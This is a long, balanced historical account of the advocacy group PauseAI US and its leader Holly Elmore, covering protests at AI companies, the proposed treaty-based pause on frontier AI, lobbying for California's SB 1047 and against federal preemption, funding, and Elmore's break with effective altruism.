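# PauseAI US under Holly Elmore: protests and lobbying

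## How PauseAI US began and what it asks for (2023 to early 2024)

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it and runs it as executive director. The group works through lawful protest, lobbying and local volunteer groups, of which it has more than 50 in 25 states by its own count. It wants a pause because it fears that people will lose control of an AI system more capable than they are, and that human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe will follow, a danger known as existential risk. PauseAI US grew out of the same movement as PauseAI Global, the international body that began in the Netherlands and often calls itself PauseAI, but the two are legally separate.

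### From an open letter to an organization

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories carried on. In May Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

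From 2014 to 2020, Elmore organized at Harvard for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and that supplies much of the funding and staff for AI safety. She took her doctorate there and then studied the welfare of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. For about ten years she had heard the arguments about AI risk without working on them. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she recalled that the people who did work on them avoided the public because they thought ordinary people would not follow the argument and politicians would think they were crazy. In the week after the letter, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent of American adults in favor of a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 percent. Elmore took these results to mean that the old reason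 for avoiding the public no longer held. She expected her colleagues to draw the same conclusion, and when few did, she took up the organizing herself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, a profile on the funder's website, she describes this as a duty to protect "sentient creatures" in a way nobody else was trying.

For most of 2023, Elmore worked alone, without an organization. The introduction to *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* calls her "an independent AI Pause organizer". She later explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she could leave her job because individual donors gave her sums of roughly $400 to $10,000 and a fund called Lightspeed made her a personal grant. The donors came from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, so effective altruists funded the start of a campaign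 whose leader would later break with their movement. PauseAI US was still being incorporated in early 2024, which is presumably why the introduction to a later interview, *The moral critic of the AI industry*, dates its founding to "2023/2024".

The word "pause" came from the open letter, which proposed a pause of six months. Elmore told a reader of her newsletter that the PauseAI groups had asked from the beginning for an indefinite pause, until it is safe to resume. The difference matters when interpreting the polls, because at least some of them were about a six-month halt, which is much less than she was proposing.

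### Two protests

Elmore held her first protest on the afternoon of September 29, 2023, outside Meta's office in San Francisco. She objected to Meta publishing the weights of its language models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. A company can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can train the safety measures out of them. Elmore's announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, asked Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risk seriously and accept responsibility for the harm its systems cause. A press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), carried her complaint that Meta, unlike other leading laboratories, planned to keep releasing weights. By her count, 25 people came, though her interviewer at The Inside View had remembered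 ten.

Elmore thought the press came partly because this was the first AI safety protest in the country, or the first at Meta. The first claim is doubtful, since PauseAI's list of past protests includes an earlier one at OpenAI in San Francisco on May 20, 2023. The list marks the Meta protest as "not officially PauseAI".

The choice of target drew criticism even from people worried about AI. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces a passage from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reporting the view that openness is the only way to ensure trust in the technology. Commenters under Elmore's call added that free weights give safety researchers better models to study and take income from the market leaders. One pointed out that Meta also released base models, which never had safety measures to remove. Elmore had not known this and said she would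 change her wording. Another argued that protest helps when nearly everyone agrees with you but nobody is paying attention, and only annoys people when many of them disagree, as they seemed to about AI risk. Elmore replied that the disagreement was mostly among technologists and on LessWrong, the forum where they were writing, while the general public already wanted AI to slow down.

The second protest, on October 21, 2023, was part of an international day of action before the UK government's AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2. *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023) had announced the day of action for seven countries (joepio is Meindertsma's forum name). The day before the event, *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023) listed seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco and Boston in the United States. The organizers asked policymakers to ban companies from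 building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to apply the rules before training starts. They asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and asked summit invitees to put safety ahead of economic growth.

Elmore judged the October event the weaker of the two. A crowd in orange shirts in a San Francisco park, addressing a meeting in another country, gave reporters no obvious conflict to describe, whereas a crowd outside a company's office did. But she thought the October message was better, because "Pause AI" needed little explaining, while explaining model weights to strangers had been harder than she expected. She planned to use the simpler demand at her next protest, outside OpenAI's office.

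### The case for going to the public

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a week of debate on pausing AI. A summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, preserved on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Holly Elmore* page, reduces her contribution to the point that supporters of a pause should be more willing to take their case to the public. Her full argument distinguished the "inside game", working within the institutions you want to change, from the "outside game", putting pressure on them from outside. People in AI safety had almost entirely played the inside game. They did technical research, quietly advised governments and took jobs at AI companies. That made sense while the subject lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable to discuss. Elmore argued that after ChatGPT the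 subject was no longer outside that window, and that a neglected half of the available tactics had suddenly become easy to try.

Elmore drew her model from animal advocacy. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies and also holds protests, while more radical activists break into farms at night to film the animals. A company facing both has a reason to settle with the more moderate group. AI companies, by contrast, had little reason to concede anything to people who depended on them for access or a salary. She thought these close ties also confused outsiders, who do not expect people to help build something they believe could kill everybody.

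Elmore spent much of the essay answering colleagues who feared that protesters would embarrass the whole field. She granted that this was possible but thought it less likely as the field grew. She worried most about politicization, and imagined Donald Trump endorsing a pause and his opponents rejecting it because he supported it. Her only real remedy was a broad coalition, and she argued that AI would become partisan whether or not her side took part.

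Other contributors criticized the aim as well as the method. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire because developers in countries that had paused would work in secret, rent computing power in countries that had not, and take less care over safety than the legal laboratories they replaced. Another participant preferred a conditional pause, beginning when tests show a model to be dangerous, and predicted that public pressure would lead companies to spend their effort on looking good. Elmore replied to the conditional proposal that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, so a pause needs a safety margin. She told The Inside View that waiting for the right moment was like planning to brake just before a cliff you cannot see. This is a fair reply to proposals that depend on precise timing, but a weaker one to Belrose, whose objection is about enforcement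 and applies whenever the pause begins.

### What the pause would stop

PauseAI US asks for government regulation of the chips needed for the most powerful AI, a halt to training runs above some threshold of computing power, and international cooperation so that no country or company builds unsafe systems. AI below the threshold would stay available. PauseAI Global has a more detailed proposal, which Elmore said in 2024 her group lobbied for.

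PauseAI (2024) set the line at GPT-4 in the version it published that October. A general-purpose system is above the line if it has more than a trillion parameters (another word for weights), if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, are exempt. A treaty signed by all members of the United Nations would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve new training runs above a much smaller size (PauseAI's example is a billion parameters), and would approve each deployment after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities.

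Inspectors would check compliance mainly by monitoring hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. As PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out, Nvidia designs almost all of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines to make them. Inspectors could track chips, visit data centers and chip factories, watch electricity use and trace spending, and governments could reward whistleblowers. PauseAI Global also thinks the industry would halt even without a treaty if any of the three firms stopped supplying it, or its government made it stop.

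Even people who want this are uncertain how well it would work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a similar treaty based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Supporters of a halt also concede that it would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The hardware method also becomes less effective over time. PauseAI expects better chips and algorithms to cut the cost of training a potentially superintelligent model to a few thousand dollars or less, so it suggests limits on publishing new training methods and on improving chips. These limits would be far more intrusive than a cap on a handful of companies. In 2023, Elmore herself warned that if computing power stayed capped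 while algorithms improved, the first big training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. She thought that scheduled, controlled increases in the cap could reduce this risk, and that the benefit of extra time for research outweighed it.

The pause would end once developers could guarantee that a more powerful system was safe, and only if that system then came under strong democratic control. The proposal does not define this guarantee. PauseAI Global accepts that the problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would become a permanent ban. Elmore has similarly said that after fifty years without progress, people might decide not to build the technology at all.

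### Effects short of a treaty

PauseAI US wants the treaty, but it tells donors that most of its good effect will probably come from "making more moderate AI Safety measures more possible". It reasons that most Americans have never heard that anyone could pause frontier AI, and that protests, press coverage and street conversations introduce the idea in a form short enough to remember. It expects that as more people voice the idea, a full halt will become a respectable position and the Overton window will move. A licensing scheme or a duty to test models, which might have looked extreme next to no regulation, would then look moderate. Constituents call and visit their representatives, who could then vote for these measures with some political cover against the industry's lobbyists.

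Elmore also argues that a pause would shift the burden of proof. Companies would have to show that their next system is safe before building it, whereas critics now have to show that it is dangerous. She told The Inside View that she would be "very happy" with a compromise that merely slowed things down, and mentioned hardware licenses and emergency powers to shut off a dangerous model. She avoided promoting such measures in public because listeners would mistake the compromise for her actual demand.

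Scholars of social movements call this mechanism a radical flank effect, in which a group with stronger demands changes how others treat the moderates in the same cause. It can also do harm if the public or officials come to see the moderates as extremists too. There is little evidence that it would help here. One commenter on the 2026 post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* cited a rough consensus among scholars that radical flanks work, but admitted having a low opinion of the field's standards and not having read the literature. Another asked whether anyone had written a convincing argument that Elmore's harsh moral criticism of individuals moves the Overton window, and doubted that such criticism had done much for animals. This second doubt is about her tone, whereas the 2023 theory requires only a very large demand, which a group can make politely.

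The simple demand also helps unite people who want it for different reasons. In late 2024 Elmore listed among her supporters artists angry about copyright and lost work, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who wanted control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and people who, like her, mainly feared extinction. Researchers on present harms and researchers on extinction had quarreled for years over which deserved attention. She argued that halting more powerful models would help with both, so a pause would leave them nothing to quarrel about. There is some sign that such alliances can form. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and Pause AI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), though its theme is keeping humans in charge of AI and it does not call for a pause. But such an alliance could weaken once one partner gets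 what it wants. A law on digital likenesses, for example, could satisfy many actors without restricting frontier training.

### "That's not realistic"

Elmore has met this objection since the beginning. In early 2024, an interviewer told her that a pause is easy to support in the abstract, but that engineers want to know which chips they could still buy, and that the UK summit had produced nothing that slowed anyone down. She answered that an advocate's job is to show support for a goal, that a simple demand is more likely than a detailed one to win that support, and that legislators will write the exceptions. She also argued that because governments move slowly, people have to start asking well before the need is obvious, and she did not count on a smaller disaster happening first as a warning. If it turned out that nobody could control the technology, she asked, "what else are you going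 to do lay down and die?"

PauseAI points to two precedents, the government bans on blinding laser weapons and on the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. These bans show that treaties can stop a technology, but neither technology promised the money and military power that states expect from AI. PauseAI Global names the race for those rewards as a main reason there is no pause yet. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also surprised and encouraged Elmore, though she acknowledged it was mild. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

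By 2026 a pause in AI development had more support than Elmore's critics in 2023 would have guessed. In September 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate, backed a pause (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026). Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign whose signatures the Center for AI Safety is to deliver to lawmakers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It is unclear how much of this PauseAI US brought about, since AI itself had changed so much in the meantime. Wide agreement also doesn't amount to pressure, and Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, noted that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

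## Protests at AI companies and the campaign for SB 1047 (2024)

In 2024, PauseAI US hired staff and divided its work between protest and lobbying. Elmore ran the protests. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, taught volunteers to write to legislators, and in August he began visiting congressional offices in Washington.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Elmore's protest at OpenAI on February 12 was largely about the company's work with the Pentagon, though she had originally planned simply to demand a pause. In January, OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Days later, news came that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI US and No AGI, a small group run by Sam Kirchner, called on OpenAI to end that relationship and accept no military clients. Dozens of people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters as employees left work and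 pleaded with the engineers to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore told the reporter that her group still wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any intellectual task a person can). She thought the policy change showed that companies will drop their own rules when those rules become inconvenient. OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly.

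The Pentagon demand drew criticism from Elmore's own side. OpenAI had said it was building open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still forbade customers to develop weapons. The protest announcement mentioned none of this, and an early version wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its "charter", a much weightier document. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the message deceptive and pointed out that the old policy had never stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract with the military. The critic had also warned Elmore in January that readers would imagine weapons work, and reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to the protest after seeing the announcement. Elmore replied that she knew the subject too well to foresee how a newcomer would read the wording,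 and that she regretted the misunderstanding. She objected to the suggestion that she had meant to mislead anyone. Another forum member found the text significantly misleading regardless of intent. This member argued that when both sides of a dispute seem to be spinning, people do nothing, which helps whoever already has more power.

PauseAI Global coordinated the next protest, on May 13, a week before governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that groups turned out in thirteen countries, with about 20 people in London. The protesters called for the pause PauseAI Global had proposed and wanted the summit to start by setting up the international agency, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models*.

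KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported about a dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that morning. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." OpenAI was announcing a new version of ChatGPT that could read a user's mood from their face, and it did not answer KQED's request for comment. The turnout was smaller than in February, when PauseAI US had a partner group and a topical grievance. With crowds of this size, protests in thirteen countries are better evidence of PauseAI's reach than of public support.

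PauseAI US called another protest for November 22, this time at Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic with a stated focus on safety, and of the big AI companies it was the closest to the community Elmore came from. In an appeal to donors, she advertised the protest as one of a series calling for a pause in frontier training. There seems to be no published head count and no public reply from Anthropic. PauseAI's list of milestones includes the February and May protests but not this one.

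### Whether protest works

No one has shown that any of the three companies Elmore had targeted since 2023 changed course because of a protest. She was not counting on that, and told donors that protests exist to move the public, which in turn moves elected officials. Reporters cover a protest when they might not cover an argument. Protests also supply what she called a "missing mood," because onlookers might expect to see people protesting if AI really were this dangerous. They give volunteers something to do together as well, and Elmore described protests as the core of the group's local organizing.

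Charlie Harrison tested this reasoning in 2023 against the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, during a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the campaign and surveyed six historians of it. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, others protested naked at the World Food Summit, and the press covered them widely. The campaign is encouraging for a small group because Harrison found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands, yet opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the EU effectively stopped approving new ones from 1999 to 2002.

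But these activists had help that AI protesters lacked. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had frightened people about food and biology, though neither involved GM crops. Green parties sat in several governments, and a single country could ban a crop on its own. In 2023 Harrison was unsure whether any policymaker supported an AI pause, and he thought this lack of allies outweighed all his reasons for optimism. He also doubted that pressure on AI companies would make them stop, because they were already losing money in pursuit of a distant reward and their products had too many uses for a boycott to work.

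Harrison thought companies might give way on smaller things. In 2018, Google announced that it would not renew Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, after about 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the project. This is perhaps the best precedent for the February protest, which also concerned military work, and it suggests that addressing signs to OpenAI's engineers was sensible. But protesters on the sidewalk lack the leverage that Google's employees had because the company needed them.

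Harrison acknowledged that he had taken part in AI protests himself, had spent only about ten hours on the wider research into social movements, and had found almost nothing on AI protest groups. GM crops also mattered little to the balance of power between states, whereas governments see AI as a race. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a companion piece on other technologies, is based on only two to four hours of work per case. Because Harrison chose a GM campaign that had won, the study can show that small protests sometimes come before a large change in policy, but not how often. A reader added that most plant scientists regard the European restrictions as a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated, which makes the campaign also an example of protest succeeding on a weak case.

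He advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, and to name a culprit, because anger brings people out more than abstract risk does. Others dislike this approach. In the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one participant described a video of protesters chanting "open ai sucks!" and calling the heads of AI companies reckless, and judged such events juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships that produce results. Both could be right, since a chant that recruits volunteers, whom PauseAI US mostly wants, may still put off a company's safety researchers.

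Crowds grew later. Nearly 200 people marched past three AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). However, several groups took part, and AI had become a much bigger subject by then.

### The break with Kirchner and Reichstadter

PauseAI US would accept AGI if developers could make it safe, but Kirchner, Elmore's partner in the February protest, told VentureBeat that nobody should build it at all. He argued that even if the machines did no harm, people would lose the meaning they find in work. Through PauseAI he met Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of civil disobedience who had chained himself to a security fence over abortion rights in 2022. They bonded over the idea of direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

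By PauseAI US's account, the pair wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the way out, but the group's leaders refused to allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Later in 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which seeks a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. PauseAI US says it has not worked with them since. Stop AI went on to block OpenAI's doors, and police arrested Reichstadter and two others for it in February 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

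PauseAI US set out its rules in a November 2025 statement, which a forum post reproduced along with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers consult the authorities and the building's security staff before a protest. They check every sign and reject any with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood. They also forbid figurative threats. One volunteer keeps the sidewalk clear. PauseAI Global has similar rules and counts property damage as violence.

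The evidence that these rules make protest more effective is mixed. Scholars in a survey Harrison cited rated strategic, nonviolent disruption as the most important organizational factor a protest group can control. European activists who destroyed GM crops made trials more expensive, and the number of trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. But studies disagree about whether disruptive protest wins or loses public support, and Harrison thought sabotaging the chip supply would drive away recruits and bring a harsh response from governments. PauseAI US also has reason to be cautious because it asks congressional staff for meetings, which gives it more to lose from an arrest.

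The split might have helped Elmore by the logic of her 2023 essay, because AI companies now faced a group more radical than hers. But the radical flank effect helps moderates only if outsiders can tell the two groups apart, and Stop AI had a similar name, the same targets, and founders who had come out of PauseAI.

### SB 1047

During the protests in San Francisco, the California legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047, the most ambitious AI safety bill in the country. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Its computing threshold was ten times the one in PauseAI Global's proposal.

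Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. It would also have had to submit the plan to the state attorney general, who could hold the developer liable if a model under its control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models. These requirements fell far short of a pause, and the blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of the bill as a duty to have a safety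 policy, disclose it and follow it.

The legislature passed the bill in August over the opposition of OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security". PauseAI US cannot easily dismiss this argument, because its own proposal also relies on a threshold of computing power. It would have to answer that the most capable systems pose the gravest danger and are, for now, also the most expensive.

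PauseAI US lobbied for the bill by getting constituents to contact their own representatives. De Simone held regular workshops on the group's public Discord server, where participants wrote emails and letters together. During the SB 1047 hearings, he had them email and call members of the State Assembly and Senate.

It is impossible to tell how much this mattered. Elmore gave donors no figures for emails, calls or participants, and named no legislator who changed position. Larger organizations were campaigning for the same bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which issued a joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Elmore also mentioned calls to the legislature but none to the governor, who vetoed the bill. The workshops do show that PauseAI US was willing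 to have its volunteers campaign for a measure much weaker than a pause, as its theory of change requires.

California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### A ballot measure that did not arrive

After the veto, PauseAI US pursued a ballot measure, which California voters can pass directly and the governor cannot veto. Elmore told donors in November 2024 that her group was working with Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, on a version of SB 1047 for the 2026 ballot and was seeking funders. The measure would have imposed strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care.

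Strict liability is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which precautions are adequate. A developer that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to find out for itself. The panel then advising California on AI policy had suggested that insurance could make companies bear the cost of the risks they create. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably would not work without liability. But strict liability does less to prevent human extinction, the danger that worries Elmore most, because nobody could collect damages afterward and a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore influence developers only through smaller accidents.

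Elmore had listed the plan among her group's "more speculative" legal projects, and it appears to have ended without a measure on the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* listed the AI proposals filed for 2026, including one on chatbots and smartphones from the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and others that would have created state commissions to oversee AI. Weil's plan needed a funder to pay for hundreds of thousands of signatures, and PauseAI US was then short of money for its own salaries.

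### First meetings in Congress

By November 2024 De Simone had met with 16 congressional offices. He chose members of both parties, especially those on panels that deal with technology, such as the Senate Commerce Committee and the House's bipartisan AI task force. When a prospective donor asked about his experience, Elmore acknowledged that he was young. He had led an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago and worked on environmental campaigns. In those campaigns he met with about 60 state offices and helped pass a clean energy law in Massachusetts and a law protecting pollinators in California.

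De Simone called the work "low-hanging fruit" because he was often the first to tell an office's staff that people might lose control of AI. He found the staff more receptive than he had expected, occasionally even to a pause. Wording mattered a good deal, so he presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation", compared it with the rules for aviation and nuclear power, and described concrete disasters without jargon.

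The hardest objection a staffer might raise was that China would build superintelligence first if the United States stopped. De Simone answered that superintelligence is a "doomsday device" that would destroy everyone no matter who switched it on, not a "weapon" that serves whichever country builds it. If that is true, winning the race is worthless and both countries have a selfish reason to stop. The argument depends on whether anybody could control such a system. A staffer who thinks American engineers probably could will still see it as a weapon and want the United States to have it first.

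To show that an agreement could hold, De Simone pointed to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and to hardware monitoring of the kind PauseAI Global proposes, including reporting mechanisms built into chips. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, whereas a pause would have to begin with the countries leading in AI.

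The same donor asked what PauseAI US could add when better-connected groups, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were already talking to policymakers. De Simone said that those two worked mostly on domestic regulation, while he argued for a treaty and against the idea of an arms race. Elmore said that her group drew its authority from grassroots support, while others relied on prestige or money, and that its blunter demand would make the other groups' requests look moderate. Her claim of grassroots support was still mostly a hope in 2024, given that the May protest at OpenAI had drawn about a dozen people. De Simone's distinction is more convincing, since policymakers who hear only about domestic rules may never consider a treaty. However, the evidence for all of this is his own report, and the number of meetings he held is a better measure of how much he worked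 than of what he achieved.

Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and another forum member expected his administration's focus on defense and China to make it harder to win support for a pause. Elmore answered that this made it more important to be there, and that her group would protest and lobby the same way whoever held office. De Simone planned to visit over 50 more offices in the next six months and hold briefings for congressional staff, although PauseAI US had full funding only until the end of the year.

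## Calls to Congress, funding and the break with effective altruism (2025)

The campaign for SB 1047 depended on states having the power to regulate AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to take that power away for ten years through preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws. PauseAI US says its volunteers helped defeat the attempt.

### The fight over state AI laws

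The House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the milder Senate version, a state that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Much was still at stake. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. California had not yet passed SB 53.

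The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worked out a revised version with Ted Cruz of Texas, and it had momentum until she backed out and joined the Democrats, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The amendment passed on July 1, during 27 hours of continuous voting, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium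 three days later, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now*.

The 99 to 1 vote makes opposition to the moratorium look broader than it was. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so Cruz himself voted to strike it after his compromise collapsed. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes a later threat to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill. That also failed, and Quartz counted two defeats in five months.

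PauseAI US told donors that it had inspired over a thousand calls from constituents to their representatives, 500 of them toward "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". It did not specify which of the two preemption attempts it meant. Callers reported their own calls through a Google form. The group notes that this misses callers who never filled it in, but it can also overcount, since the reports aren't verified and one person can submit the form several times. PauseAI US was trying to raise $10,000 for two years of software that would let people call from its website and would log each call automatically. Nine supporters had given $6,375. The group has since reported 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails, a total that can't be compared with the earlier one because it includes emails.

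Five hundred calls, spread evenly over the Senate, come to five per office. They would have mattered most in Tennessee and other states with wavering Republican senators, but PauseAI US gave no breakdown by state. Other groups also called. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credits a "massive coalition" and mentions calls by the federation's members "along with many others". The moratorium would very likely have failed without PauseAI US, which was a small part of that coalition.

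The technology and AI companies on the other side spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures from the watchdog Issue One cited by Quartz. That is over a hundred times what PauseAI US expected to spend on everything in a year.

### A small budget

PauseAI US had nearly run out of money before 2025 began. Some of its early support came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund had given the group several "speculation grants", which are advances to applicants before its main round of decisions, so Elmore was surprised to get nothing in the main round of 2024. The fund expected to distribute about $19 million of Tallinn's money in that round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In November 2024, Elmore appealed for $150,000 to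 keep the group going until the middle of 2025. Its costs were then about $300,000 a year, including $260,000 for salaries, and she had just hired Lee Green to run operations.

One donor responded with a single bitcoin, worth $90,000. Giving it through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, avoided capital gains tax, which made the gift about a third larger. The donor was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still concentrated on technical research, which seemed unlikely to succeed in time. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on tax filings, lists a $100,000 grant in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund, to cover the period to mid-2025. This grant probably includes the bitcoin, in which case one person supplied more than half of what Elmore had asked for.

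A year later the group's finances had improved. Elmore projected a budget of $440,000, with a staff of three, and wanted to raise $1 million in 2026 to build a reserve and hire staff. When a forum member mentioned her "fundraising challenges", she objected that she had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that she had done all the fundraising herself with no experience. She thought her mix of donors made PauseAI US more independent than charities that depend on one or two large funders.

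American tax law also restricts how PauseAI US can use its money. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A charity can instead choose a fixed limit of 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends in a year. It may use at most a quarter of that allowance to urge the general public to contact legislators. On a budget of $440,000, the limits would be $88,000 and $22,000. A group with little money and many volunteers can meet these limits fairly easily, because they apply to spending and the hours that unpaid volunteers put into calls and visits don't count. Protests don't count either, unless they urge people to act on particular legislation.

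### Elmore's case against the AI safety establishment

On December 23, 2025, Elmore told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that she no longer considered herself one of them. Her post asked for donations and attacked the AI safety establishment, meaning the funders, research groups and policy organizations that have led work on AI risk, many of which are tied to effective altruism. By then she seldom commented on the forum. Its moderators had featured one of her posts and, in the same week, reprimanded her for how she expressed her anger at other members.

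Her central claim is that AI companies capture the people who try to influence them. She says employees who join to change a company from within soon start rationalizing together, and because they are used to nuanced argument, they always find a reason to stay. In other comments on the forum, Elmore called the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She did not object to safety research in theory, but argued that research that depends on the newest models leads people to the companies that own them, which then hire those people.

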